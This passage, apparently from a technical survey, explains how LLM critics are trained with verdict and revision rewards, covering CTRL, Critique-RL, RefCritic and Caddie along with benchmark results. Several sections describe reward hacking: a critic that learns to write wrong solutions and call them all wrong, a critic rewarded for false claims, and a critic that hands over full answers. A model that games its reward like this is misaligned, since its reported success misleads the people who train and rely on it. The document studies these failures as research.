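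After GRPO training with this reward, a 4-billion-parameter critic labeled every step correctly in 74.7% of held-out proofs, up from 48.2%. The same critic trained instead on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels, did so in 60.3%. The test proofs came from the same process as the Lean-labeled training data, which favors the Lean labels, but training on those labels also gave better results on three of four outside benchmarks. The practical gain was small, since the critic picked a correct proof from 16 attempts at an olympiad problem 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random pick.

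The labels are also less reliable than Lean itself. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 re-examine a sample of the failing steps. In four categories of failure that concerned the formal version, Claude judged 77% to 93% of the steps sound, so the researchers removed those categories. In each of the two largest remaining categories, it judged 13 of 30 steps sound. If Claude was right, many of the labels train the critic to report errors that don't exist. The reward also doesn't depend on the critic's explanation, so a critic can earn it by flagging the right step for the wrong reason.

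### Training the critic and the generator together

When a model is trained to solve problems through reinforcement learning, it produces many solutions that are known to be right or wrong. Yang and colleagues reused these to train the same model as a critic. They call sampling several solutions to a question a first-order rollout, and sampling several critiques of a solution a second-order rollout. They first fine-tuned the model on 1,339 critiques written by GPT-5. Each reinforcement learning update then used both solutions and critiques, rewarding solutions for the right answer and critiques for the right verdict.

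A 7-billion-parameter model trained jointly on solutions and critiques averaged 59.3% accuracy on five sets of math problems, compared with 56.7% when trained on solutions alone. Its verdicts were 78.6% accurate, compared with 73.8% when trained on critiques alone. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's verdicts were only 59.6% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. All these runs used the same questions, but joint training took more computation.

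Training only the critiques failed when the model also kept writing new solutions to critique. It appeared to learn to write wrong solutions, which is easy, and then call them all wrong. Training solutions and critiques jointly removes this shortcut because wrong solutions lose reward. Using a fixed set of solutions prepared in advance also prevents it.

*FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) has the model solve a problem and judge its solution in one output, which cut training time to 51–71% of what earlier methods needed. A correct solution gets a reward of 1 if the model approves it and 0.5 if it doesn't. A wrong solution gets 0.25 if the model recognizes the error and 0 otherwise. If the solution is correct with probability p, approving it gives an average reward of p, and rejecting it gives 0.25 + 0.25p. Approval therefore gives the higher average reward whenever p is above one third,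 which encourages some of the overconfidence the method was meant to reduce.

Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, train a critic alongside a separate model that writes code. The coder writes eight programs for each task, and tests show which ones pass. The critic writes a short diagnosis and then a verdict, and its probability of "pass" serves as the program's score. The test results enter the critic's training as targets instead of rewards, through a loss with three parts:

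- The first part raises the probability of the true verdict.
- The second compares a passing program with score s₁ to a failing one with score s₂. It equals max(0, 0.2 − (s₁ − s₂)), so it disappears once the passing program scores at least 0.2 higher.
- The third applies to failed programs and trains the critic to name the type of failure that the tests recorded, such as a timeout or a wrong library call.

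When a critic predicts the failure type, a program can check part of its reasoning without a meta-verifier. The check is coarse, since a critic can correctly predict a timeout but blame the wrong loop.

| Critic | Ranks a passing program above a failing one | F1 for the type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, without training | 60.4% | 38.2 |
| Trained separately to rank programs | 67.5% | 53.0 |
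| Trained alongside the coder | 72.8% | 64.6 |

The coder passed an average of 48.3% of tasks across six benchmarks, compared with 44.9% after reinforcement learning without a critic. Some of that gain came from using the critic at test time, when it chose which programs to run and advised the coder if they all failed.

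## Rewarding critiques that lead to a successful revision

A verdict reward depends only on the critic's final judgment, so a critic can earn it with useless advice. To reward the advice itself, a builder can let a generator act on it. The generator answers a task, the critic writes several critiques of the answer, and the generator writes a revision for each critique. A program checks the revisions, and each critique receives

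R = 1 if its revision passes, and R = 0 otherwise.

Training changes the critic but not the generator. If the generator also improved, critiques could start to receive higher rewards without being any better. The builder only has to send text to the generator and read its replies, so the generator can be a commercial model with secret parameters. *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) trains small models this way to write advice for such generators. The revision reward requires a way to check the revised work, such as unit tests, but no human ratings or reference critiques.

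### RL4F and Retroformer

*RL4F* (Akyürek et al., 2023) trained a critic with 770 million parameters to help GPT-3, a model more than 200 times its size. It first fine-tuned the critic on example critiques, then trained it with PPO, using the similarity between GPT-3's revision and a correct answer as the reward. When the task was to sort words alphabetically, it calculated similarity by counting the words that had to be inserted, removed or replaced to reach the correct list, dividing by the length of the longer list, and subtracting the result from 1. A revision whose only error is leaving out one of four words therefore earns 0.75.

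GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly at its first attempt. After it revised them using critiques from the fine-tuned critic, only 38.9% were correct. The training critiques described artificial errors, such as a deleted or repeated word, and GPT-3 makes different ones. Training the critic with reinforcement learning on GPT-3's actual revisions raised the figure to 66.1% after a single round of critiques, barely above the 65.9% GPT-3 reached when its only feedback was the fixed sentence "Improve the answer." Over several rounds, the critic's feedback corrected up to seven more lists, while the fixed sentence sometimes led GPT-3 to scramble lists it had already sorted.

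*Retroformer* (Yao, Heinecke and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to agents that can retry a task. After each attempt, a 7-billion-parameter critic reads what the agent did and how it scored, then writes a short diagnosis and a plan for the next attempt. The critic's reward is the change in score from that attempt to the next. The agent samples with little randomness, so the researchers attribute most of the change to the critique.

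With GPT-3 as the agent and four retries, the trained critic raised success on simulated household tasks to 100%, compared with 84% for critiques from an untrained model. Its advantage was much smaller on questions that required searching Wikipedia (54% against 50%) and on online shopping (36% against 35%). This critic is given the score, so it only has to explain a failure, while a critic that works without test results also has to detect it.

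### The two stages of CTRL

CTRL, the code critic that Xie and colleagues trained, sees test results only indirectly and only during training. The critic and the generator both start as Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter model, and the generator stays fixed. The training set contains 18,820 competitive programming problems with tests. If Q is the critic with parameters θ, and π is the generator, the objective is to maximize

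J(θ) = E[R(y′)], with c sampled from Q(c | x, y) and y′ from π(y′ | x, y, c).

The average is over problems x, first programs y, critiques c and revisions y′. A revision earns a reward of 1 only if it passes every test. The average includes first programs that already pass, so the critic can also earn the reward by recommending no changes to a correct program.

An untrained critic seldom helps. On CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems, Qwen2.5-Coder solved 7.88% at its first attempt and 8.36% after critiquing its own programs. It solved 11.76% when it could see the test results while writing the critiques, but only 8.97% when the generator received the raw test results without a critique. The model could rarely find a failure by itself, but it could often explain one it was shown.

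The first stage of training uses this ability. The researchers run each program and turn the result into a hint for the model that writes the training critiques.

| Test result | Hint |
|---|---|
| Every test passes | The program is correct, and brief praise is enough |
| Every test fails | The program is entirely wrong, and the critique should suggest starting again |
| Some tests fail | An input, the expected output and the actual output |
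| The program crashes | The code and the error message |

For the `n_lists` function, a test might append a 5 to the first list and expect `[[5], [], []]`. A hint that the actual result was `[[5], [5], [5]]` makes the shared list easy to diagnose. The researchers tell the critic not to mention the hint and discard critiques that do. They then remove the hints and fine-tune the critic to write the same critiques from only the problem and the program.

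This stage raised the F1 of the critic's verdicts, averaged over passing and failing programs, from 61.2 to 68.6. It did not improve the final programs on average, because revisions based on the critiques broke more working programs as well as fixing more failing ones.

The second stage trains the critic with GRPO, using the revision reward and a KL penalty. For each problem, the researchers sample four initial programs. The critic writes eight critiques of each program, and the generator revises the program once per critique. GRPO then computes the critiques' advantages from the eight test results.

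### A noisy reward

Each reward depends on which critique the critic samples and which revision the generator then samples, so a good critique can receive a reward of 0 and a useless one can receive 1. Suppose revisions succeed 30% of the time after one critique and 10% of the time after another. With one revision each, the better critique gets the higher reward 27% of the time, the worse one does 7% of the time, and they tie 66% of the time. If the reward is instead the average over five revisions, the better critique gets the higher reward 66% of the time and the worse one 10%, but the generator has to write five times as many revisions.

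Most builders accept the noise that comes from judging a critique by a single revision. Yang and colleagues, who train solutions and critiques jointly, propose rewarding a critique by the share of several revisions that are correct, but they sample only one to limit computation. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) also defines its reward as an average and uses a single attempt by default. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) samples several revisions per critique, but its reward comes from preferences between the revisions and the original response.

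Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, but its value network made unstable predictions. They suggest that a critique's quality depends on the whole text, so the network could not learn which parts led to the reward. Whether a revision succeeds also depends partly on chance, so even a perfect network could only predict a probability such as 0.3, while every reward it learned from would be 0 or 1. GRPO avoids the problem because it has no value network.

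The evidence against PPO is thin, since Xie and colleagues show only a curve of the value network's average prediction and no results for a critic fully trained with PPO. Akyürek and colleagues found that PPO worked best of the methods they tried. Their critiques were short and their reward gave partial credit, which probably made the reward easier to predict.

Partial credit can also help GRPO when success is rare, because it leaves fewer groups in which every critique gets the same reward. *SCOPE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores programs partly by their progress on the tests, so two revisions that both fail can still receive different scores. It rewards a critique with the revision's score minus the original program's score. This subtraction has no effect under GRPO, because all critiques in a group concern the same program, and subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't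 change how far each one is from the group's mean.

*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) gives more weight to improvements in work that is already good. If s is the original score and s′ the revised one, both between 0 and 1, the reward is

ln((1 − s + η) / (1 − s′ + η))

where η is a small positive constant. With η close to zero, an improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.69, while one from 0.10 to 0.15 earns only 0.06. If revisions can only pass or fail, the formula makes no difference to a GRPO group.

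Zhang and colleagues also reward critiques for resembling a teacher's and for their quality, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. They warn that a critic trained on test results alone may exploit the noise in them. Reinforcement learning with the combined reward raised the number of solved problems from 62 to 69 out of 175 on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming problems, and from 62 to 63 out of 148 on another benchmark. The untrained critic already reached 64 on LiveCodeBench, so the benefit of training was small there.

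### Repeated revision as two rates

A critic can go on critiquing each new revision, and errors as well as repairs then accumulate. Xie and colleagues model this process with two rates. Let a be the share of answers that are right, k the share of right answers that stay right after a revision, and f the share of wrong answers that the revision fixes. After one round, the share of right answers is

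a′ = k·a + f·(1 − a).

Xie and colleagues ran a simulation with assumed values, in which 10% of answers start out right. With a strong critic, 90% of right answers stay right and 30% of wrong ones become right, so accuracy after one round is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 36%. With a weak critic, the rates are 70% and 15%, so accuracy is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 20.5%.

| Rounds | Strong critic | Weak critic |
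|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 36.0% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 51.6% | 26.3% |
| 3 | 61.0% | 29.5% |
| 5 | 69.9% | 32.2% |
| Limit | 75.0% | 33.3% |

Progress stops when each round breaks as many answers as it fixes. Setting a′ equal to a gives the limit

a* = f / (1 − k + f).

The strong critic's limit is 0.3 / 0.4 = 75% correct. Out of 100 answers at that accuracy, a round breaks 10% of the 75 right ones and fixes 30% of the 25 wrong ones. Both come to 7.5 answers, so accuracy stays at 75%. Each round multiplies the distance to the limit by k − f, which is 0.6 for the strong critic and 0.55 for the weak one.

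The limit does not depend on the starting accuracy. If half the answers start out right, the weak critic lowers accuracy to 42.5% after one round and eventually to 33.3%. A critic that raises accuracy on hard problems can therefore lower it on easy ones, even if its two rates stay the same.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula, and *MarkovScale* (2026) also models repeated revision with two states, right and wrong. Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured the rates for eight models in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions fit well, and accuracy approached the same limit from different starting points. But those models had no outside critic and revised their answers after being asked the question again.

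### Results with the original generator

The table shows how CTRL performed on CodeContests with Qwen2.5-Coder as the generator. The last two columns are shares of all programs.

| Critique | Correct at the end | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Self-critique | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| CTRL after the supervised stage | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| CTRL after reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
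| The same, two rounds | 14.18% | 7.27% | 0.97% |
| The same, three rounds | 15.15% | 8.12% | 0.85% |

With the supervised critic, revision turned 3.03% of all programs from correct to incorrect, and reinforcement learning cut this to 0.85%. Only 7.88% of programs were correct before revision, so the supervised critic led to 38% of the correct programs being broken, compared with 11% for the final critic. Reinforcement learning raised final accuracy by 3.4 percentage points. Most of that gain, about 2.2 points, came from breaking fewer correct programs, and the other 1.2 came from fixing more incorrect ones.

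After one round, the critic matched the 11.76% that the untrained model had reached when given the test results, even though the critic saw no test results for the programs it was criticizing.

The two-rate model overestimates accuracy after further rounds. In the first round, CTRL fixed 5.1% of wrong programs and broke 10.8% of right ones. If those rates held, accuracy would reach 15.0% after two rounds, 17.8% after three and 22.0% after five. The reported figures are 14.18%, 15.15% and 16.24%. The easier errors are probably fixed first, leaving programs that are harder to repair. Revision also stops once the critic labels a program correct, so any wrong program given that label stays wrong.

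On easier problems the gains were smaller. One round with CTRL raised accuracy from 30.54% to 33.21% on LiveCodeBench and from 77.83% to 78.84% on MBPP+, a set of basic Python tasks. When accuracy is already high, critiques can break more programs than they fix. On MBPP+, one round with GPT-4o's critiques fixed 3.81% of all programs and broke 4.18%. If every round fixed the same share of wrong programs and broke the same share of correct ones, accuracy would level off at about 76%, below the starting point. After five rounds it had fallen to 74.60%, compared with 78.68% after five rounds with CTRL.

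### Results with GPT-4o as the generator

Xie and colleagues then paired the same critic with a stronger generator that the critic had not trained with. The table shows the share of programs that were correct after one round, unless otherwise noted.

| Critic | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.61% | 32.32% | 77.67% |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 20.24% | 35.36% | 76.67% |
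| GPT-4o | 20.97% | 34.82% | 77.41% |
| CTRL | 23.03% | 33.39% | 77.83% |
| CTRL, five rounds | 25.45% | 34.11% | 77.94% |

What the CTRL critic learned from a weaker generator carried over only in part to GPT-4o. On CodeContests, its critiques helped GPT-4o more than GPT-4o's own did, which is encouraging for using small models to help supervise larger ones. On LiveCodeBench, however, the trained critic did worse than the model it started from, even after five rounds. Averaged over the three benchmarks, one round with CTRL gave 44.75%, compared with 44.09% for the untrained critic and 44.40% for GPT-4o.

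The value of a critique depends partly on whether the generator can carry out its advice. In experiments on writing tasks, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, 2026) gave the same critiques to smaller and larger generators. The larger ones followed the critiques more closely and improved more. When the researchers kept the generator fixed and replaced a small critic with a larger one, a judge rated the critiques more highly, but the revisions improved little on average.

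### What a successful revision establishes

A critique earns a reward of 1 when the revised program passes the available tests, even though the generator might have succeeded without it. GRPO removes some of this undeserved credit. If the generator succeeds regardless of the critique, every critique in the group earns 1 and none gains an advantage. Lucky successes still reward some useless critiques, but over many samples the reward favors critiques that raise the chance of success, so it can train a useful critic.

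The reward never measures whether the critique's statements are true, however many samples the builder takes. A CTRL critique printed by Xie and colleagues illustrates this. The task is to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The program counts the substrings that meet each condition and adds the two totals, so it counts a substring twice if it meets both. For the string "10" and k = 1, it returns 6 instead of 3.

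The critique correctly says that the program mishandles this overlap. It also falsely says that the program doesn't consider every substring, and recommends checking them all with nested loops. Following that advice would fix the real bug, because the new program would count each substring once. If the revision passed, GRPO would reinforce the false statement along with the true one.

The advice would also make the program slower, which lowers the reward only if a test times out. With CTRL's critiques, 16.61% of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs on LiveCodeBench timed out, up from 10.54% without a critique. The revisions also differed more from the original programs than revisions made after self-critique. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that the critic recommends structural changes where they are needed. But a critique can also be rewarded if it leads the generator to start again, even if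 it doesn't identify the error.

Inaccurate critiques can also precede good revisions in other kinds of work. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a language model criticized its own answers for harmful content and then rewrote them. Its critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful. For large models, skipping the critique made no noticeable difference. A revision reward does not score a critique's correctness separately. Cooper and colleagues do when they rate critiques of arguments, because adding a false claim to a good critique usually leaves it just as strong.

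The reward doesn't require the critique to be readable. Akyürek and colleagues warn that a critic could drift away from ordinary language if other text led the generator to better revisions, although they saw little sign of this. Polezhaev and colleagues point out that on short tasks, a critic may also learn to solve the problem itself and give the generator the answer to copy.

Reinforcement learning with the revision reward also barely improved CTRL's verdicts, raising their F1 from 68.6 to 69.1. Xi and colleagues found that rewards based only on revisions could make critics either too cautious or too eager to suggest changes.

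## Combining verdict and revision rewards

In *Critique-RL*, Xi and colleagues examined why revision rewards do little to improve a critic's verdicts, and then combined them with a verdict reward. They first tested three kinds of revision reward on grade-school math problems, using a 3-billion-parameter critic and a fixed generator.

| First answer and revision | Success reward | Improvement reward | Correction reward |
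|---|---|---|---|
| Right, stays right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right, becomes wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong, becomes right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, stays wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the three rewards produced a good critic. The success and improvement rewards made the critic overcautious, so its critiques turned fewer right answers into wrong ones but hardly got better at fixing wrong answers. With the correction reward, the critic became overeager. It fixed more wrong answers but continued to spoil right ones. In each case, the critic's verdicts improved on either right or wrong answers and got worse on the other kind.

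### Why two of the rewards are equivalent

If the first answer scores s and the revision scores s′, the success reward is s′ and the improvement reward is s′ − s. As in *SCOPE*, subtracting s makes no difference when a method compares only critiques of the same answer:

(s′ᵢ − s) − mean(s′ − s) = s′ᵢ − mean(s′).

Xi and colleagues use RLOO, which subtracts from each reward the average of the other rewards in its group. Suppose a critic writes four critiques of a correct answer, and only the revision that follows the fourth is wrong. The success rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the improvement rewards are 0, 0, 0 and −1. Both sets of rewards give the first three critiques an advantage of +0.33 and the fourth an advantage of −1.

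The correction reward gives 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, so the advantages are a fifth as large, at +0.07 and −0.2. It equals the success reward for wrong first answers, so its only effect is to make damage count less. GRPO would remove even this difference, because dividing by the group's standard deviation restores the original scale. When GRPO compares critiques of the same answer, switching between these three rewards therefore can't by itself make a critic bolder or more careful.

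### When criticizing an answer pays

A simple calculation suggests why the rewards push critics in different directions. Suppose an answer stays the same if the critic approves it. If the critic criticizes it, the generator fixes a share f of wrong answers and damages a share d of right ones. For an answer that is right with probability p, the expected success reward is p for approval and (1 − d)p + f(1 − p) for criticism. Criticism earns more only if

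p < f / (f + d).

The table gives this threshold for a weak and a stronger critic. The last row adds a verdict reward of 0.2 to the success reward.

| Reward | Fixes 5%, damages 10% | Fixes 30%, damages 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Success or improvement | 33.3% | 75.0% |
| Correction | 71.4% | 93.8% |
| Success plus 0.2 for the right verdict | 45.5% | 62.5% |

Under the success reward, the weak critic gets the most reward by approving an answer that is 60% likely to be wrong, because its criticism does more harm than good. It then writes few criticisms and gets little training in writing better ones. Under the correction reward, the stronger critic gets the most reward by criticizing even an answer that is 90% likely to be right. The verdict reward moves both thresholds toward 50%, where the critic gives whichever verdict it estimates is more likely to be correct. Xi and colleagues did not test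 this explanation. They suggest only that revision rewards neglect the accuracy of verdicts.

### Training the verdict first

Their remedy has two stages, which follow supervised fine-tuning on 6,000 critiques. In the first, the critic earns only the verdict reward, with a KL penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. In the second, it earns

R = s′ + 0.2 · (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0)

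minus a penalty for drifting from the first-stage model. The verdict term and the penalty are there to keep the critic from losing its accuracy while it learns to give advice. The weight of 0.2 comes from the paper's main text, but an appendix selects 0.9, so anyone who copies the method should test both.

Qwen2.5-7B solved 45.74% of the competition problems in the MATH benchmark without a critic. Revising its answers with a critic trained from the same model raised this to 53.86% when the researchers trained the critic with CTRL, and to 58.40% when they used Critique-RL. The CTRL critic's verdicts were 71.42% accurate, and the Critique-RL critic's were 85.20% accurate. This run of CTRL used a much smaller model than the original and trained it on math instead of code, so the comparison is more informative about the reward than about the published CTRL critic.

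The advantage shrank when the same 7-billion-parameter critics critiqued answers from a 72-billion-parameter generator. On 500 MATH problems, Critique-RL raised accuracy from 79.14% to 80.34%, and CTRL raised it to 79.40%. On TheoremQA, a set of questions from mathematics, science and finance that the critics were not trained on, the generator got 21.38% right. CTRL's verdicts there were 21.13% accurate, about what a critic would score by approving every answer. Critique-RL's were 46.63% accurate, still below the 78.62% that a critic would score by rejecting every answer.

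Xi and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method, using Qwen2.5-3B. AQuA is a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

| Training | MATH, after revision | MATH, verdicts | AQuA, after revision | AQuA, verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% | 56.7% | 69.9% |
| No first stage | 47.6% | 79.7% | 53.9% | 66.5% |
| No second stage | 45.9% | 78.7% | 54.7% | 68.2% |
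| Second stage without verdict term or drift penalty | 47.3% | 77.7% | 53.5% | 61.6% |
| Improvement reward in second stage | 48.2% | 82.6% | 53.9% | 68.4% |
| Correction reward in second stage | 47.7% | 82.0% | 54.7% | 68.4% |

The row for the improvement reward gives a rough idea of how much these results vary by chance. If RLOO compared critiques of the same answer, as it normally does, this reward should have trained the same critic as the success reward. Yet accuracy on AQuA differs by 2.8 points between the two, and most of the other differences on AQuA are no larger.

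Removing the verdict term and the drift penalty together caused the clearest loss, lowering verdict accuracy by 5.1 points on MATH and 8.3 on AQuA, though the experiment can't separate their effects. Skipping the first stage did less harm, lowering accuracy after revision by one point on MATH. Keeping a verdict reward throughout may therefore matter more than training on it first.

The two stages also had different effects. On MATH, the first stage raised verdict accuracy from 66.5% to 78.7%, but accuracy after revision only from 44.2% to 45.9%. The second stage raised accuracy after revision to 48.6% and continued to improve verdict accuracy.

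### Three other combinations

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, trained 14-billion-parameter critics of math solutions for 600 steps with the verdict reward and then for 300 steps with

R = (1 if the verdict is right) + (share of eight revisions that are right).

The second term counts only if the first answer is wrong and the critic has called it wrong. A critic that approves a wrong answer therefore gets no credit if the revision happens to be right. For a right answer, only the verdict matters. Each group of eight critiques can require 64 revisions, and the compute this takes is the main reason the researchers postponed the revision reward.

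Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, trained a single model to write web pages, criticize them and revise them. As critic, the model reads the page's code and judges whether it meets each requirement. The verdict reward is

D = (accuracy on failed requirements) + (accuracy on satisfied ones) − 1,

so calling everything broken earns zero if both kinds are present. After 15 updates with this reward, the critic earns the average improvement over three revisions plus 0.2 · D. One pair of critiques illustrates why the second part is needed. Both critiques gave the same verdicts on a petition page and had a D of 0.75, but only one found the error that disabled the signing button, and only its revision repaired the button.

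*ProCrit* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combined the rewards from the start. Its critic reviews another model's reasoning about whether a post with an image is sarcastic, and scores that reasoning 0, 1 or 2. The critic's reward is the score minus 1 if the model's answer is right, and 1 minus the score if it is wrong. The critic also gets +1 if the revision fixes a wrong answer and −1 if it makes a right answer wrong. With only two possible answers, this amounts to the improvement reward. Correct formatting adds another point.

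The table compares the orders of training using accuracy after revision for Critique-RL and RefCritic, benchmark scores for WebLoop (the web-page system), and F1 for ProCrit.

| Rewards | Critique-RL, 3B, MATH | RefCritic, 14B, olympiad problems | WebLoop, 9B, WebRise | WebLoop, 9B, WebGen-Bench | ProCrit, 7B, sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 45.9 | 53.6 | 40.5 | 33.2 | 82.6 |
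| Revision only | 46.1 (CTRL) | – | 38.0 | 34.6 | 82.2 |
| Both from the start | 47.6 | 54.3 | 39.5 | 33.2 | 83.1 |
| Verdict first, then both | 48.6 | 55.7 | 41.5 | 38.9 | – |

Training the verdict first gave the best result wherever researchers tried it. It beat using both rewards from the start by 1.0 to 2.0 points in three columns and by 5.7 in the fourth. However, the runs may have differed in length, because dropping a stage of Critique-RL probably also removed that stage's 500 updates. ProCrit did not train its critic in stages, so it provides no evidence about staging.

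Each comparison also comes from a single laboratory and uses one small model, always from the Qwen family. Even within RefCritic, the benefit of the second stage depended on the model. For a 14-billion-parameter model already trained to reason at length, adding the revision reward raised accuracy after revision from 55.1% to 56.3% on one contest, lowered it from 73.5% to 72.8% on another, and made almost no difference on the olympiad problems. A model that already gives useful advice may gain little from the revision reward, which takes more computation.

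The method may not transfer easily to other tasks either. Meng and colleagues adapted Critique-RL to web pages by training only the critic. Their version scored 28.5% on WebGen-Bench, while the same loop of writing, criticizing and revising scored 31.1% without training. On WebRise, their version scored one point higher than the untrained loop. A competing team's adaptation may not show the method at its best, but the WebGen-Bench result is a reason to include the untrained loop in any comparison.

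### Signs to watch during training

Final accuracy alone can't show that a critic is becoming overcautious or overeager, because an increase in corrections can offset an increase in right work made wrong. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about training the model that responds to criticism, and it applies equally to the critic. A builder should track four numbers on held-out work: verdict accuracy on right work, verdict accuracy on wrong work, the share of wrong work that revision corrects, and the share of right work that revision makes wrong.

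| Verdicts on right work | Verdicts on wrong work | Correction rate | Damage rate | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve | Get worse | Flat or falling | Falling | Overcautious critic |
| Get worse | Improve | Rising | Flat or rising | Overeager critic |
| Improve | Improve | Flat | Flat or falling | Right verdicts, but advice that doesn't help |

Verdict accuracy alone can be misleading in the same way. On problems from a 2025 mathematics contest, supervised fine-tuning raised the verdict accuracy of one of Tang and colleagues' critics from 51.8% to 80.6%, but accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The generator had solved only 14.4% of the problems before revision. If the test used a representative sample of its answers, a critic that rejected every answer would have had a verdict accuracy of about 86%.

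The damage rate is easier to interpret when split into two parts, the share of correct outputs that get revised and the share of those revisions that introduce an error. *LEDGE* (2026) splits it this way for a critic that checks generated images and writes instructions for an editing model. The untrained critic sent 65 of 888 correct images (7.3%) for editing, and 23 of those edits (35%) made the image wrong, which gives a damage rate of 2.6%. If the first rate rises during training, the critic is sending more correct images for editing, and if the second rises, its instructions have become more harmful or the editor is carrying them out badly.

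## Critics that advise agents, and critics that hand over the answer

An agent works through a task in many steps, such as searching, running commands or moving objects, and an early mistake can ruin everything after it. Retroformer's critic gives advice after an attempt ends, for use in the next one. A critic that interrupts can save the current attempt, but it has to judge unfinished work, and its reward depends on many later steps that the agent takes by itself.

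### Branching from the middle of a task

Polezhaev and colleagues train such a critic with a method they call Caddie. It uses the revision reward, with the rest of the attempt in place of a revision:

1. The agent, which training leaves unchanged, starts a task and stops at a random step among the first ten.
2. The critic reads everything so far and writes 16 critiques, each with a short analysis and advice for the next steps.
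3. For each critique, the agent continues from the same point with that critique in its context until the attempt ends.
4. A critique earns 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. A malformed critique earns −1.
5. The rewards update the critic through DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups with equal rewards and samples new ones.

Because all 16 continuations start from the same point, comparing them removes the effect of an easy task or a lucky start. The large group also wastes less training when success is rare, because a group provides no training signal if all its rewards are equal. At a success rate of 5%, this happens in 44% of groups of sixteen, about half the share for groups of four. Averaging five continuations per critique gave similar final results to using one, so the researchers used one, which required less computation.

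Both the critic and the agent were Qwen3-4B, and the critic had no supervised fine-tuning on critiques. The tests used MuSiQue, whose questions require combining two to four facts, and ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. During the tests, the agent could ask for advice up to three times per attempt.

| Critic | MuSiQue, 20 supplied passages | MuSiQue, Wikipedia search | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
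| None | 21.56% | 10.38% | 23.79% |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 23.25% | 16.06% | 20.24% |
| Kimi K3, prompted | 29.13% | 19.19% | 30.22% |
| Caddie | 46.88% | 21.13% | 49.72% |

The standard errors are between 1.6 and 3.4 points, so the two large gains are unlikely to be due to chance. With Wikipedia search, however, the trained critic's score can't be distinguished from that of Kimi K3, a much larger model.

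The timing of advice matters a great deal. In separate runs with the same kind of critic and a single critique at a fixed step, success on the supplied passages was 17.75% when the critique came at step 3 and 33.69% when it came at step 5. Letting the agent decide when to ask avoids choosing a step, but agents may not ask. *How to Train Your Advisor* let frontier models call the advisor, and they rarely did. Caddie's prompts urge the agent to ask at least once.

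### Advice for other agents and other tasks

Polezhaev and colleagues then gave the critic to larger agents it had not been trained with. The table shows the agents' success on MuSiQue with supplied passages.

| Agent | No critic | Kimi K3 as critic | Caddie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.44% | 36.00% | 41.63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.63% | 41.13% | 55.94% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.56% | 30.19% | 51.00% |

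Kimi K3 did worse with its own advice but better with advice from a 4-billion-parameter critic. The scores may overstate how much the critic improved the agents' research. An answer counts only if it matches a reference answer almost word for word, so a critic can also raise scores by telling an agent when to stop and answer briefly. With Wikipedia search, the gains were 0.8 points for the two Qwen agents and 6.2 for Kimi K3.

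The critics also advised agents on tasks unlike those they were trained on. In simulated customer service for a shop, advice from the critic trained on supplied passages raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 50.31% to 59.06%. On DeepDive, a set of questions that require web search, the same critic lowered it from 48.83% to 44.53%, while the critic trained with Wikipedia search left it almost unchanged, at 49.80%. The 4.3-point drop is only about 1.2 standard errors, so it could be chance. A plausible explanation is that the critic learned from the small agent, which tends to stop on DeepDive before it has enough evidence and so benefits from advice to search further. The same advice distracts the larger agent, which keeps searching after it has found the answer.

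### Why the critic starts solving the task

When Polezhaev and colleagues applied the method to step-by-step mathematics, the critic behaved differently. After a few hundred training steps, it increasingly wrote out solutions that the generator could simply follow.

The reward favors critics that hand over the answer. Suppose the generator copies any full solution it receives. If the solution is right with probability p, the critique earns p on average. If the critic gives a hint instead, the generator has to finish the work, and the hint earns q on average, where q is the probability that the generator succeeds. Writing out the solution therefore earns more whenever p > q. A solution that is certain to be right earns the maximum reward of 1, which a hint can match only if the generator is certain to succeed.

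The table shows a made-up group of four critiques, with each reward averaged over many continuations. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.36.

| Critique | Average reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct full solution | 1.0 | +1.39 |
| Good hint | 0.6 | +0.28 |
| Vague hint | 0.4 | −0.28 |
| Wrong full solution | 0.0 | −1.39 |

The correct solution gets five times the advantage of the good hint. Training also makes wrong solutions less likely, so p rises and writing out the solution becomes the better choice on more problems. In effect, this trains the critic to solve problems. Averaging over more continuations doesn't remove the incentive to write out the solution, because the solution has the higher expected reward.

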